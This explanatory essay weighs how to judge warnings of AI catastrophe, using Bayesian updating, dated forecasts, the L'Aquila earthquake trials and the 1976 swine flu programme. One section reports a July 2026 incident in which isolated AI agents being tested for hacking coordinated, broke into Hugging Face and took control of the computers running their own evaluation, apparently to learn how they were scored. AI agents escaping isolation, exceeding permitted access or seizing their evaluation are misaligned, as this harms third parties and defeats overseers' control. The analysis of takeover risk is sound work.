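Applying the criteria also requires knowing what other experts think, because a warner who defies a mistaken consensus scores higher. Bayesian Investor considers Clarke and Eddy's portrait of Yudkowsky fairly good but finds an error on this point. They wrote that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years, but fewer than half did. Of the remaining criteria, Yudkowsky most easily meets the three that require the predicted disaster to be enormous, unprecedented and outlandish. Anyone who predicts human extinction meets those, whatever the cause and however poor the argument.

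## Do years without an AI catastrophe discredit earlier warnings?

A few years without a catastrophe should barely change anyone's opinion of most warners, because most of them expected only a small share of the danger to fall in those years. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, gives the size of the change. A listener starts with her odds that the warner is right rather than a rival forecaster, multiplies them by the probability the warner gave to those years passing without a catastrophe, and divides by the probability the rival gave to the same outcome.

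Suppose a listener thinks a warner and a rival are equally likely to be right about AI risk. At the end of 2022, the warner put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, with the same risk every year, while the rival saw no risk. The warner's estimate works out to about 0.29% a year, which implies a probability of about 0.989 that four years pass without a catastrophe. The rival's estimate implies a probability of 1. After four such years, at the end of 2026, the listener's belief in the warner should have fallen from 50% to 49.7%. Even if there is no catastrophe by 2100, it should fall only to 44%. At the end of 2026, the warner also has little reason to change his mind, and should still put the risk for the rest of the century at about 19%.

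If he had said there was a 50% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2026, the same four years would reduce her belief in him to 33%. In general, if a warner gives catastrophe a probability of q by some date and none occurs by then, her belief in him falls from 50% to (1 − q)/(2 − q).

Most people who warn of AI catastrophe expect more of the risk to come later, when AI systems will be more capable, so quiet early years count even less against their warnings. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), which put the risk at about 33%, gives a hypothetical timeline in which AI is as clever as a human genius in the 2030s and able to kill everyone in the 2040s. Someone who expects that timeline is as confident that 2026 will be quiet as someone who sees no danger.

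### Warnings tied to a capability level

Some people who warn of AI catastrophe say what kind of AI would be dangerous but not when it will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that if anybody builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, he expects everyone on Earth to die soon afterwards, but he has repeatedly declined to give a date. Until such a system exists, he and someone who sees no risk both expect no catastrophe, so years without one don't affect his standing.

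Years without a catastrophe don't discredit a warning about more capable systems if the danger really does depend on capability. Similarly, years of bicycle traffic don't refute an engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a forty-tonne lorry. But the engineer has named a weight that anyone can measure. People who warn about AI become evasive if they won't say how to recognise the dangerous level of capability, or if they raise it whenever a system passes the old one. According to Mother Jones, AI models are already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, so anyone who expected humans to lose control of AI at that point would now need to explain why they haven't.

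When someone warns that AI could cause a catastrophe once it reaches a certain level of capability, a listener can ask how likely AI is to reach that level by a given year and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. If the answers are 30% and 50%, the combined probability is 15%. If the year passes and no system has reached that level, the person loses some credibility as a forecaster of technology, but the 50% remains untested because it applies only to a system that nobody has built.

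Suppose a warner and someone who said there was no risk start out equally likely to be right. If people build the system and survive, the probability that the warner was right would fall from 50% to 9% if he had put the risk at 90%, but only to 44% if he had put it at 20%. He should also say beforehand how long people must survive for the test to count. Otherwise he can reply that the system is still waiting to act. Reassurances can be just as hard to test, since a promise that humanity will notice the danger in time and stop also concerns a moment that has not yet come.

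### Whether survivors can learn from their own survival

Some people object that years without a catastrophe are no evidence about the risk of extinction, because only survivors can look back on them. This argument draws on *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), in which Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom showed how survivors can underestimate past dangers.

For example, suppose that half of all planets like Earth suffer a certain catastrophe. Every planet that escapes it later produces scientists, but only a tenth of the others do. Out of 100 planets, scientists would appear on the 50 that escape and on 5 of the others, so only 5 of the 55 planets with scientists would have the catastrophe in their past. Those scientists would see a rate of 9% when the true rate was 50%, because they cannot see the rest of the record, which is called the anthropic shadow.

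Applied to AI, the argument is that people could only have observed survival. The warner and his rival would then both have given that observation a probability of 1, so the listener should stay at 50% whatever the warner predicted.

Critics answer with the philosopher John Leslie's story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, because he was much more likely to survive if they did. Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that catastrophes nobody could have discovered do not bias our estimates the way survivorship bias would.

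The critics seem to be right about the years since 2022, because the listener was already alive when the warner spoke and could have died since, just as the prisoner could have. The distant past is harder to judge because philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence.

The dispute hardly matters for a warner who said 20% by 2100, since the listener's belief in him would be 50% instead of 49.7%. It matters much more for someone who said 50% by 2026, because the listener's belief would be 50% instead of 33%. The shadow applies only to extinction, so a warner who predicted mass death or a loss of control can't use it to discount a decade in which neither happened.

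### What earlier warners had said

At The New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount AI safety advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". But the best-known warnings had not predicted that those systems would end the world. An open letter in March 2023 called for laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and a one-sentence statement that May said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither gave a date or a probability. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about the danger, did give a timeframe in 2023, when he said he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. That period runs until 2043, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

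Astral Codex Ten's 2023 essay also listed other people's stated probabilities, from 2% for Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky, but gave no deadlines. Listeners can't count a year without a catastrophe against such estimates unless they assume a deadline.

Roose's complaint applies more strongly to calls for regulation. In 2023 the think tank The Future Society proposed strict requirements for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations, arguing that seriously misaligned models of that size could threaten humanity's existence. Models above the lower limit were already in public use. The proposal was strictly a precaution, not a forecast, but people naturally assume that anyone who demands urgent action thinks the danger is close. Since so many harmless models have passed the lower limit, it is fair for people to think less of it.

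Critics' most common example is GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. Headlines soon called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

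Sceptics see GPT-2 as the first false alarm and say OpenAI won publicity by treating a weak program as a menace. OpenAI's defenders reply that it took a modest precaution while it studied the problem. The sceptics have a point about OpenAI's judgement, since the feared flood of fake news did not come that year. But OpenAI had warned about spam and forgery, not human extinction, so the episode is very weak evidence about anyone's p(doom).

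### The Hugging Face attack as partial confirmation

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

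Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, sees this attack as close to what he has been warning about. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe the attack as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover, because the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. It differed mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

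The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman draws the opposite conclusion from such failures. In Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, recorded in October 2026, he argues that things can go badly wrong without causing human extinction, and that people then get a chance to stop. The economist Noah Smith, who had raised his estimate of P(doom) about tenfold, discussed a similar idea in Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, which has a chapter called "Why Incidents of Rogue AI Lower P(Doom)".

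Suppose a warner had given such an attack a 60% chance by the end of 2026, and a reassurer had given it 20%. The attack would raise a listener's belief in the warner from 50% to 75%, a far larger change than four quiet years could cause in the other direction. But both would need to have written down their numbers beforehand, because after an attack almost anyone can find a reason to have expected it.

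The attack doesn't count against Korman either, since he also expects security failures. He and Christiano disagree about whether people can recover from one. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Korman can point out that the agents did limited harm and that people found them. Christiano can reply that OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to reach its conclusion, which would be a long time if the agents were much more capable.

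He thinks that a company might not recover from a similar incident involving a far stronger model, which could keep seizing more control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), finds that plausible but doubts that most people do. Mowshowitz also lists better endings. An AI might stop seeking control once it got the score it wanted, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. The July attack is therefore good evidence that AI agents will break rules to understand or improve their scores, but much weaker evidence about whether humanity could stop a more capable swarm.

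### Forecast dates that moved later and then earlier

The standing of people who warn of AI catastrophe has also risen and fallen with the apparent speed of AI progress. In August 2025, when many people found OpenAI's new model GPT-5 disappointing, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. He argued that doomers had predicted that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models performed about equally well. That December, MIT Technology Review interviewed prominent warners for *The AI doomers feel undeterred* and found that they were still concerned.

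Sacks had a point against anyone who expected runaway progress by mid-2025, but the most discussed scenario of that year, *AI 2027*, predicted roughly the dull summer that occurred. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the scenario in April 2025: AI agents would improve only gradually through 2026, overtake people in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The essay's subtitle added, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

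Kokotajlo's group then began to move its dates.

| When | Milestone | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI fully automates coding | about 3 to 5 years later than in the group's previous model |
| April 2026 | an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | the same | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI can do all parts of AI research | likely in 2027 (Eli Lifland's earlier median was about 2030) |

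The first change comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the second from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the third from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The press treated the later dates almost as a retraction. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in its headline that the expert had changed his mind. Kokotajlo had written that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He had moved his forecast for superintelligence to about 2034, but he had not said that it would be safe.

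The dates moved earlier again mainly because of a report METR published on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described as making in one year the progress that would have taken roughly two. METR thought AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

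There are good reasons to treat the estimate cautiously. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this makes the work harder for others to check, but said that publishing the details could help rivals speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones.

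Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project announced that all its forecasters now thought AI would probably be able to take over AI research sometime in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of automated research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting (*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi). He also thinks anyone who made a large revision should have made it earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), he points out that employees of the AI companies had been saying much the same thing for months.

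Good forecasters can revise their forecasts often. A forecaster who has already taken all her evidence into account cannot know which way her next revision will go. Repeatedly postponing a predicted catastrophe as its date approached would be suspicious, because anyone could predict the next delay, but Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later. The size of the changes does show how uncertain his dates are. A forecast that moves several years later and then most of the way back within a year is weak evidence either way.

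Some warners also made the opposite error from the one Sacks had in mind and were too calm about how fast AI would progress. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that METR's report and other evidence suggested. In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which Patel called "relatively modest timelines" in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Christiano now says that his most obvious mistake was to expect slower progress.

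### The dated warnings of autumn 2026

Several people who warned of AI catastrophe gave short deadlines that November, so people will soon be able to check whether anything happened. Christiano discussed the subject in three Hinton Lectures and an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals, "call[ing] the shots", with nobody able to stop them. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, responding to the AI Futures Project's update.

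| Warner | What he said | Belief in him if the period is quiet, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, lecture | "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" | no number to use |
| Christiano, podcast | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" | 47.4% if he meant 10% |
| Christiano, quoted by Mother Jones | a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown | no number to use |
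| Lifland | "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future "within 3-12 months" | no number to use |
| Shlegeris | "maybe 20%" within a year that AI misalignment stops people living normally | 44% |

Christiano also said that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes they won't, and he gave no deadline, so three years without a takeover would not show that his estimate was wrong. He told Patel that the risk over the next year would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers went full speed ahead.

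Lifland's worry doesn't specify a probability. A quiet year would lower his estimate from 50% to 49% if he had 5% in mind, but to 33% if he had 50% in mind.

Shlegeris gave the clearest number but the broadest outcome. He counted death and enslavement, but also "collateral damage" such as the release of bioweapons or the start of a major war. This is broader than AI catastrophe, so a war or bioweapon release could prove him right without an AI takeover. People would also have to agree that misaligned AI caused it, and they might not.

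A listener should not count every warning that hasn't come true as a separate failure, because METR's report influenced several of the people who gave them. They also belong to a small professional circle. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has given a similar warning, is married to Paul Christiano.

Their forecasts of technology are easier to test. Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If it doesn't arrive, a reader who started at even odds between him and a rival who had thought it impossible would then put 40% on Christiano. If 2027 ends without AI that can automate all white-collar work, the same reader would put between 26% and 39% on the AI Futures Project's forecasters, depending on where each one's estimate fell in the group's range. Those are larger drops than a quiet year would cause for Shlegeris, but they would mainly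 discredit the dates, not the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous. If governments or companies slow AI down, as the warners want, the forecasts no longer apply.

Many people have already made up their minds without waiting to see whether the warnings come true. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere and doesn't try to judge whether their warnings are true, but he thinks they describe the end of the world too calmly to convince anyone. He writes that he would be out of his mind with fear if he believed humanity had a 10% to 50% chance of going extinct next year. A calm tone is weak evidence about the size of the risk, since people who study a danger for years may learn to discuss it calmly, but it may still affect how many people believe them.

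The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) sets out three possibilities: the people warning of AI catastrophe are spectacularly wrong, they are exaggerating for relevance or funding, or they are right. A year without a catastrophe would count against their being right, but it would not show whether they were honestly mistaken or exaggerating, because no catastrophe would occur in either case.

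Someone who keeps renewing a warning with a short deadline should eventually lose credibility. If Shlegeris gave the same 20% probability every year and nothing happened, a listener who started with even odds that he was right should lower that probability to 25% after five years and 10% after ten.

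## Who pays for a wrong warning, and who for a wrong reassurance?

A forecaster who is wrong may lose credibility or a job, and one Italian official almost went to prison. These penalties may not reflect how much the mistake harms other people. A forecaster can keep a post after giving a false reassurance that contributed to many deaths, or lose a career over a false alarm that did little harm.

| Case | The speaker | The institution | The public |
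|---|---|---|---|
| Warned, and disaster follows | gains credit, though critics may have punished the warning first | gains trust if it acted, loses trust if it didn't | suffers whatever the precautions failed to prevent |
| Warned, and no disaster follows | faces mockery, sometimes dismissal | loses money and some trust | pays for the precautions and any harm they do |
| Reassured, and disaster follows | loses little if most others said the same, a great deal if people can tie the words to deaths | faces inquiries and lawsuits | suffers losses that precautions could have reduced |
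| Reassured, and no disaster follows | loses nothing and often gains standing | loses nothing | loses nothing that time, but may come to trust an empty forecast |

Sometimes no catastrophe follows a warning because the warning worked. If people take precautions and nothing happens, the warner often cannot prove that anything would have happened otherwise, so observers may treat her as if she had been wrong.

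### Failing in company

Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that failing conventionally is better for a reputation than succeeding unconventionally, a remark that Scharfstein and Stein's model echoes. He was describing people who manage other people's money and answer to a committee or a board. The committee or board thinks an investor who ignores short-term fashion is rash. Its members attribute his success to luck and show him little mercy if he fails.

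Earlier in the chapter, Keynes writes that investors' usual convention is to assume that the present state of affairs will continue unless they have a specific reason to expect a change. Where people think the same way about danger, someone who says there will be no disaster is being conventional, and if she is wrong, many others will be wrong too.

The blogger Scott Alexander described experts who take advantage of this in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces and answers in *Rock is Strong* (thezvi). In one example, a security guard ignores every noise, assuming it is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often.

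Another of his examples is an island whose volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists occasionally tell the queen that the lava looks strange, and she punishes them when nothing happens. She promotes their rivals, who always say that the volcano is not erupting, until nobody at court studies the lava.

Suppose an honest volcanologist would catch every eruption, but to do so she must issue one warning a decade, each with about a 1% chance of being right. Over a forty-year career, there is a 96% chance that all four of her warnings will be false alarms. If they are, a rival who never looks at the volcano and never issues a warning will retire with a perfect record. The queen cannot tell from their results that only the honest volcanologist was protecting the island.

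Alexander also warns that someone who already thinks a disaster is 99.9% unlikely may consult several experts, hear them all say it won't happen, and become even more certain. If the experts were only repeating the same rule of thumb, she has learned nothing from them.

Mowshowitz blames the queen more than the volcanologists, because she said she wanted warnings and then punished people for giving them. He suggests that she work out how often alarms should occur and become suspicious if years pass without one. But he defends one of Alexander's villains, a weatherman who never predicts a hurricane. He argues that cancelled voyages cost a port a great deal, and that if the other forecasters' warnings come true only 2% of the time, the town may do better without them. Mowshowitz makes an exception for dangers that could kill everyone, including unsafe AI, because the possible loss is much larger.

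### L'Aquila, where both sides faced the law

In October 2008 small earthquakes began to shake L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy that larger earthquakes had mostly destroyed in 1461 and 1703. Prosecutors counted 69 tremors in January 2009 and 100 in March (Hall, 2011, *At Fault?*). Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, measured radon gas with four home-made detectors and told people when he expected a shock. Nobody has shown that radon levels can reliably predict earthquakes in the short term, and an international commission later found that he had made two false forecasts. On 30 March, according to Giuliani, civil protection officials cited him for causing public alarm and forbade him to make further statements.

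The next day the government's commission on major risks met in L'Aquila for an hour. Enzo Boschi, who ran the national geophysics institute, said that a great earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but that he couldn't rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Department of Civil Protection, said on television that he saw "no danger" and that scientists had assured him the tremors were a good sign, because they were releasing energy. When a journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed. Two of the commission's scientists later told prosecutors they strongly disagreed with the claim about energy, and several members pointed out that he had given the interview before the meeting. His lawyer replied that De Bernardinis was a hydraulic engineer and had repeated what scientists told him.

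Late on 5 April another tremor struck. Vincenzo Vittorini, a local surgeon, remembered that his father had always taken the family outdoors after a shock. This time, with the official reassurances in mind, he persuaded his wife and daughter to stay in their flat. At 3:32 the next morning, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought the building down and killed them both. The earthquake killed 309 people in all.

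An honest forecast would not have sounded very alarming. Research on other Italian earthquake zones had found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks in such a series are followed by a major earthquake within days. L'Aquila had roughly 73,000 inhabitants, so even someone who knew how many people a major earthquake would kill would have put the average resident's risk of dying at about one in 12,000. The risk was higher in a fragile building, however, and a night in the car is a small inconvenience. With a figure and some practical advice, families could have decided for themselves whether to sleep outside, but De Bernardinis's statement gave them no reason to consider it.

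Prosecutors charged him and six scientists with manslaughter. More than 5,000 researchers signed a letter objecting that nobody can predict earthquakes. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, said he knew that, and accused the seven of assessing the risk badly and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. In October 2012 a judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In his written reasons, quoted by Physics World, he described the defendants as taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by the head of civil protection.

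An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. The judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge's *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, 2015). They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to a suspended term of two years (PreventionWeb's *Italy court overturns conviction of scientists over quake warning*). Residents outside the courtroom shouted "shame" and said that the state had acquitted itself (Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). INGV, the institute that Boschi had led, reports in *Verdict of the Supreme Court* that Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

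Giuliani and the reassurers were both judged largely by whether an earthquake struck. Giuliani got into trouble within days of his forecasts, while the reassurers faced no penalty until people had died and more than three years had passed. Even then, the case concerned only 29 of the deaths, according to Eos. After the earthquake, The Guardian called Giuliani "The Man Who Predicted An Earthquake", although his method was no more reliable than before.

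### What the convictions did to the next forecast

Three months after the convictions, tremors shook the Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany, and officials told people to leave their homes. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto Garfagnana tweet comune uscite di casa scossa non arriva* (2013) describes thousands of people in the streets and hundreds in their cars, but no earthquake came. The BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* quotes Franco Gabrielli, by then the head of civil protection, calling such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman complained about how scientists now reported risk: "If the risk is between zero and 40%, today they'll tell us it's 40".

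Gabrielli and his spokeswoman worked for the department whose former deputy head had just been convicted, so they had a motive to criticise the verdict. But in January 1985, a televised warning had also sent residents of the same valley outdoors for an earthquake that never came, and the head of civil protection at the time faced an investigation for causing panic. Forecasters therefore had a reason to reassure people after the 1985 investigation and a reason to warn them after the 2012 verdict, regardless of how likely an earthquake was.

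Some experts chose to say nothing. Boschi told Hall that he used to answer journalists' questions but had stopped, because "Scientists have to shut up." A scientist who stays silent avoids blame for a wrong warning or a wrong reassurance, but the public loses the benefit of his knowledge.

### The epidemic that did not come in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus that experts thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control, said a wide outbreak that winter was a strong possibility and recommended vaccinating the whole country. The warning became more certain as it passed up through the government. The health secretary wrote to the budget office that there would be a major epidemic and that projections showed a million American deaths. President Gerald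 Ford announced the vaccination programme in March.

Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December. The virus never spread far beyond the base. But the vaccine raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, by about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies at least 400 extra cases. The government halted the programme in December and later paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation. In February 1977, the new administration's health secretary removed Sencer from his post.

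The warning was defensible, since a small chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 could justify a large effort. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, whom the new health secretary asked to review the affair, were more critical of how officials had acted on it. Officials had decided to vaccinate people at the same time as they decided to make the vaccine, when they could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus reappeared. In 2006 Sencer still maintained that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little.

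He lost his job, but his career recovered. He became New York City's health commissioner in 1982, and his former agency later named its museum after him. The people paralysed by the vaccine suffered much more from the false alarm than he did.

Those victims were also unusually easy to identify, which helps explain why the programme became a scandal. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a forecast's harms are spread thinly across society, no single person has enough reason to complain. They also ask whether harm should mean being worse off than if nobody had published the forecast. By that test, the people injured by the vaccine in 1976 were harmed, and so is a patient who dies because a precaution delayed a drug, though neither the patient nor the forecaster may know it.

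### Scientists who understate and voters who forget

If false alarms are embarrassing enough, experts may understate a danger even when nobody threatens them. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists do this, and called it "erring on the side of least drama". One example they gave was the United Nations climate panel's 2001 projection of sea level rise. Its central estimate was less than 2 millimetres a year at first, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues attribute such errors to scientific norms of restraint and detachment, which lead researchers to demand more evidence for dramatic results than for dull ones.

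That explanation is plausible, but forecasts can also be too low because scientists do not yet understand something. The panel's 2007 report left out part of the possible flow of ice into the sea because nobody could model it well. AI researchers also may not share the climate scientists' habit. The median answer in their latest large survey was 10%, which has become a conventional figure. A researcher who gives that figure and is wrong will have made the same mistake as many colleagues, unlike one who says zero or 90%.

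Politicians can expect little credit for acting on warnings, which makes warners less useful to them. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with American presidential election results, county by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters may not have noticed the preparation, since a relief cheque is much easier to see than damage that was prevented.

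### Who would be left to blame an AI reassurer

Suppose a commentator cares only about her reputation and must either warn of an AI catastrophe or say there is nothing to worry about. She would lose one unit of standing for a false alarm and ten for a false reassurance, if anyone survived to blame her. If people would survive every possible catastrophe, warning is safer for her once she thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 9%. If they would survive only half of the possible catastrophes, the threshold rises to 17%, and if they would survive only a tenth, it rises to 50%. If any catastrophe would certainly cause extinction, reassurance is always safer for her because nobody would be left to blame her. For the same reason, a forecaster who is scored only in worlds where people survive gets the best score by giving extinction a probability of zero.

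Society's threshold depends on how much a precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. The commentator's calculation includes neither, so she may keep quiet about a danger that justifies expensive precautions or warn loudly about one that doesn't.

The penalty for a false reassurance may come too late to matter. A court could still punish De Bernardinis in 2012, but an executive who calls AI safe in 2026 may have sold his shares and retired before anything goes wrong, and he can share the blame with everyone else who said the same. Saying flatly that there is "no danger" is riskier for him, because the recording is easy to replay to millions of survivors after a disaster that kills thousands.

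People can mock someone for decades for a mistaken warning about AI. But if her warnings lead governments to restrict AI unnecessarily, she bears only a tiny part of the harm. Patients may wait longer for treatments and companies may lose sales, and most of them will never connect the loss with her. Someone who wrongly reassures people would likewise bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe that his advice made more likely. Neither has much selfish reason to consider how an error would harm other people.

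### Whether the warnings helped the companies

Warnings can also do harm by strengthening the people they were meant to restrain. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the large language models behind chatbots, argues that this has already happened. He thinks predictions of imminent artificial general intelligence gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival.

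Marcus's main example is the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus believes governments are now using unreliable systems in war partly because people warning about AI oversold those systems. He adds that the melodrama distracts people from cybercrime and fake pornography, and may leave nobody listening when a more dangerous system arrives.

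Marcus wants more work on AI safety, so he isn't simply defending the industry. But his evidence for the causal claim is thin. He says only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive. Warners can reply that investors and generals could see for themselves what the products did, and that the companies' salesmen were promising world-changing AI anyway. They can also point to progress since the summer of 2025, when Marcus wrote that forecasts of two to three years did not "even pass the sniff test" and listed failures such as illegal chess moves. Mother Jones now describes AI models as superhuman at mathematics, which makes it harder to say that the warnings were mostly hype.

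That reply does not fully answer Marcus, because an accurate warning can advertise a product just as an exaggerated one can. A government that is told a technology could overpower every rival has a reason to control it, but also a reason to want it first. No one knows how much the warnings added to a race that already had money and military interest behind it. If Marcus is right, the public was harmed and the companies profited, while the people who gave the warnings lost very little.

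### The time scale decides who is safer

Before a disaster, people who warn of it are mostly penalised more than people who offer reassurance, at least among those who expect life to go on as usual. Warners can suffer as soon as they speak, as Giuliani did, and each year without a disaster makes them look worse, even when it is weak evidence against them. Reassurers have not yet been proved wrong. The advantage reverses in groups that already expect catastrophe, where doubters risk their standing as soon as they speak.

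After a disaster that leaves survivors, people who gave warnings have the advantage, including some who reasoned poorly. In Italy this advantage lasted at least until the Garfagnana evacuation, nearly four years after the earthquake. AI may have entered a similar period with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which made it riskier to make reassuring statements about AI agents. If no larger accident follows, the older pattern will probably return.

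For extinction that reversal never comes, so the advantage stays with reassurers, except where a warner's audience pays her in attention or money now.

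## What became of earlier doomsayers and of the people who contradicted them?

The deadlines for many twentieth-century predictions of famine, shortage and collapse have passed, so we can see what the forecasters gained or lost over a whole career. But nobody has a complete list of such predictions. People remember the ones that failed absurdly and the outsiders who turned out to be right, and forget most of the rest, including nearly all the routine reassurances. Famous cases therefore can't show how often warnings come true.

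A writer can also pick cases to suit almost any conclusion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* goes through a century of fears that technology would destroy civilisation, from bomber aircraft to nuclear winter and overpopulation, and observes that civilisation is still here. It accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. But such a list could hardly include a correct prediction, because few people would be left to publish it if civilisation had ended.

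The essay *The Doomers Were Right* argues that people who warned of cultural decline often got roughly what they feared, and that later generations stopped minding. For example, people no longer recite poetry, sing together for entertainment or let children roam alone as they used to. Readers objected that the essay had cherry-picked its examples and that losing a custom is nothing like extinction. Its defenders replied that a few good examples are enough to refute the idea that doomsayers are always wrong. That is true, but a few examples are not enough to estimate how likely the next doomsayer is to be right.

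Famous cases are better for comparing how audiences treated people who were right with how they treated people who were wrong. But they leave out people whose mistakes ended their careers before they could become famous.

### Paul Ehrlich's famines

In an article that The Washington Post reprinted in March 1968, Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, predicted "vast famines" sometime between 1970 and 1985 (Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes the passage). *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne and published that year, put the famines in the 1970s and said hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs".

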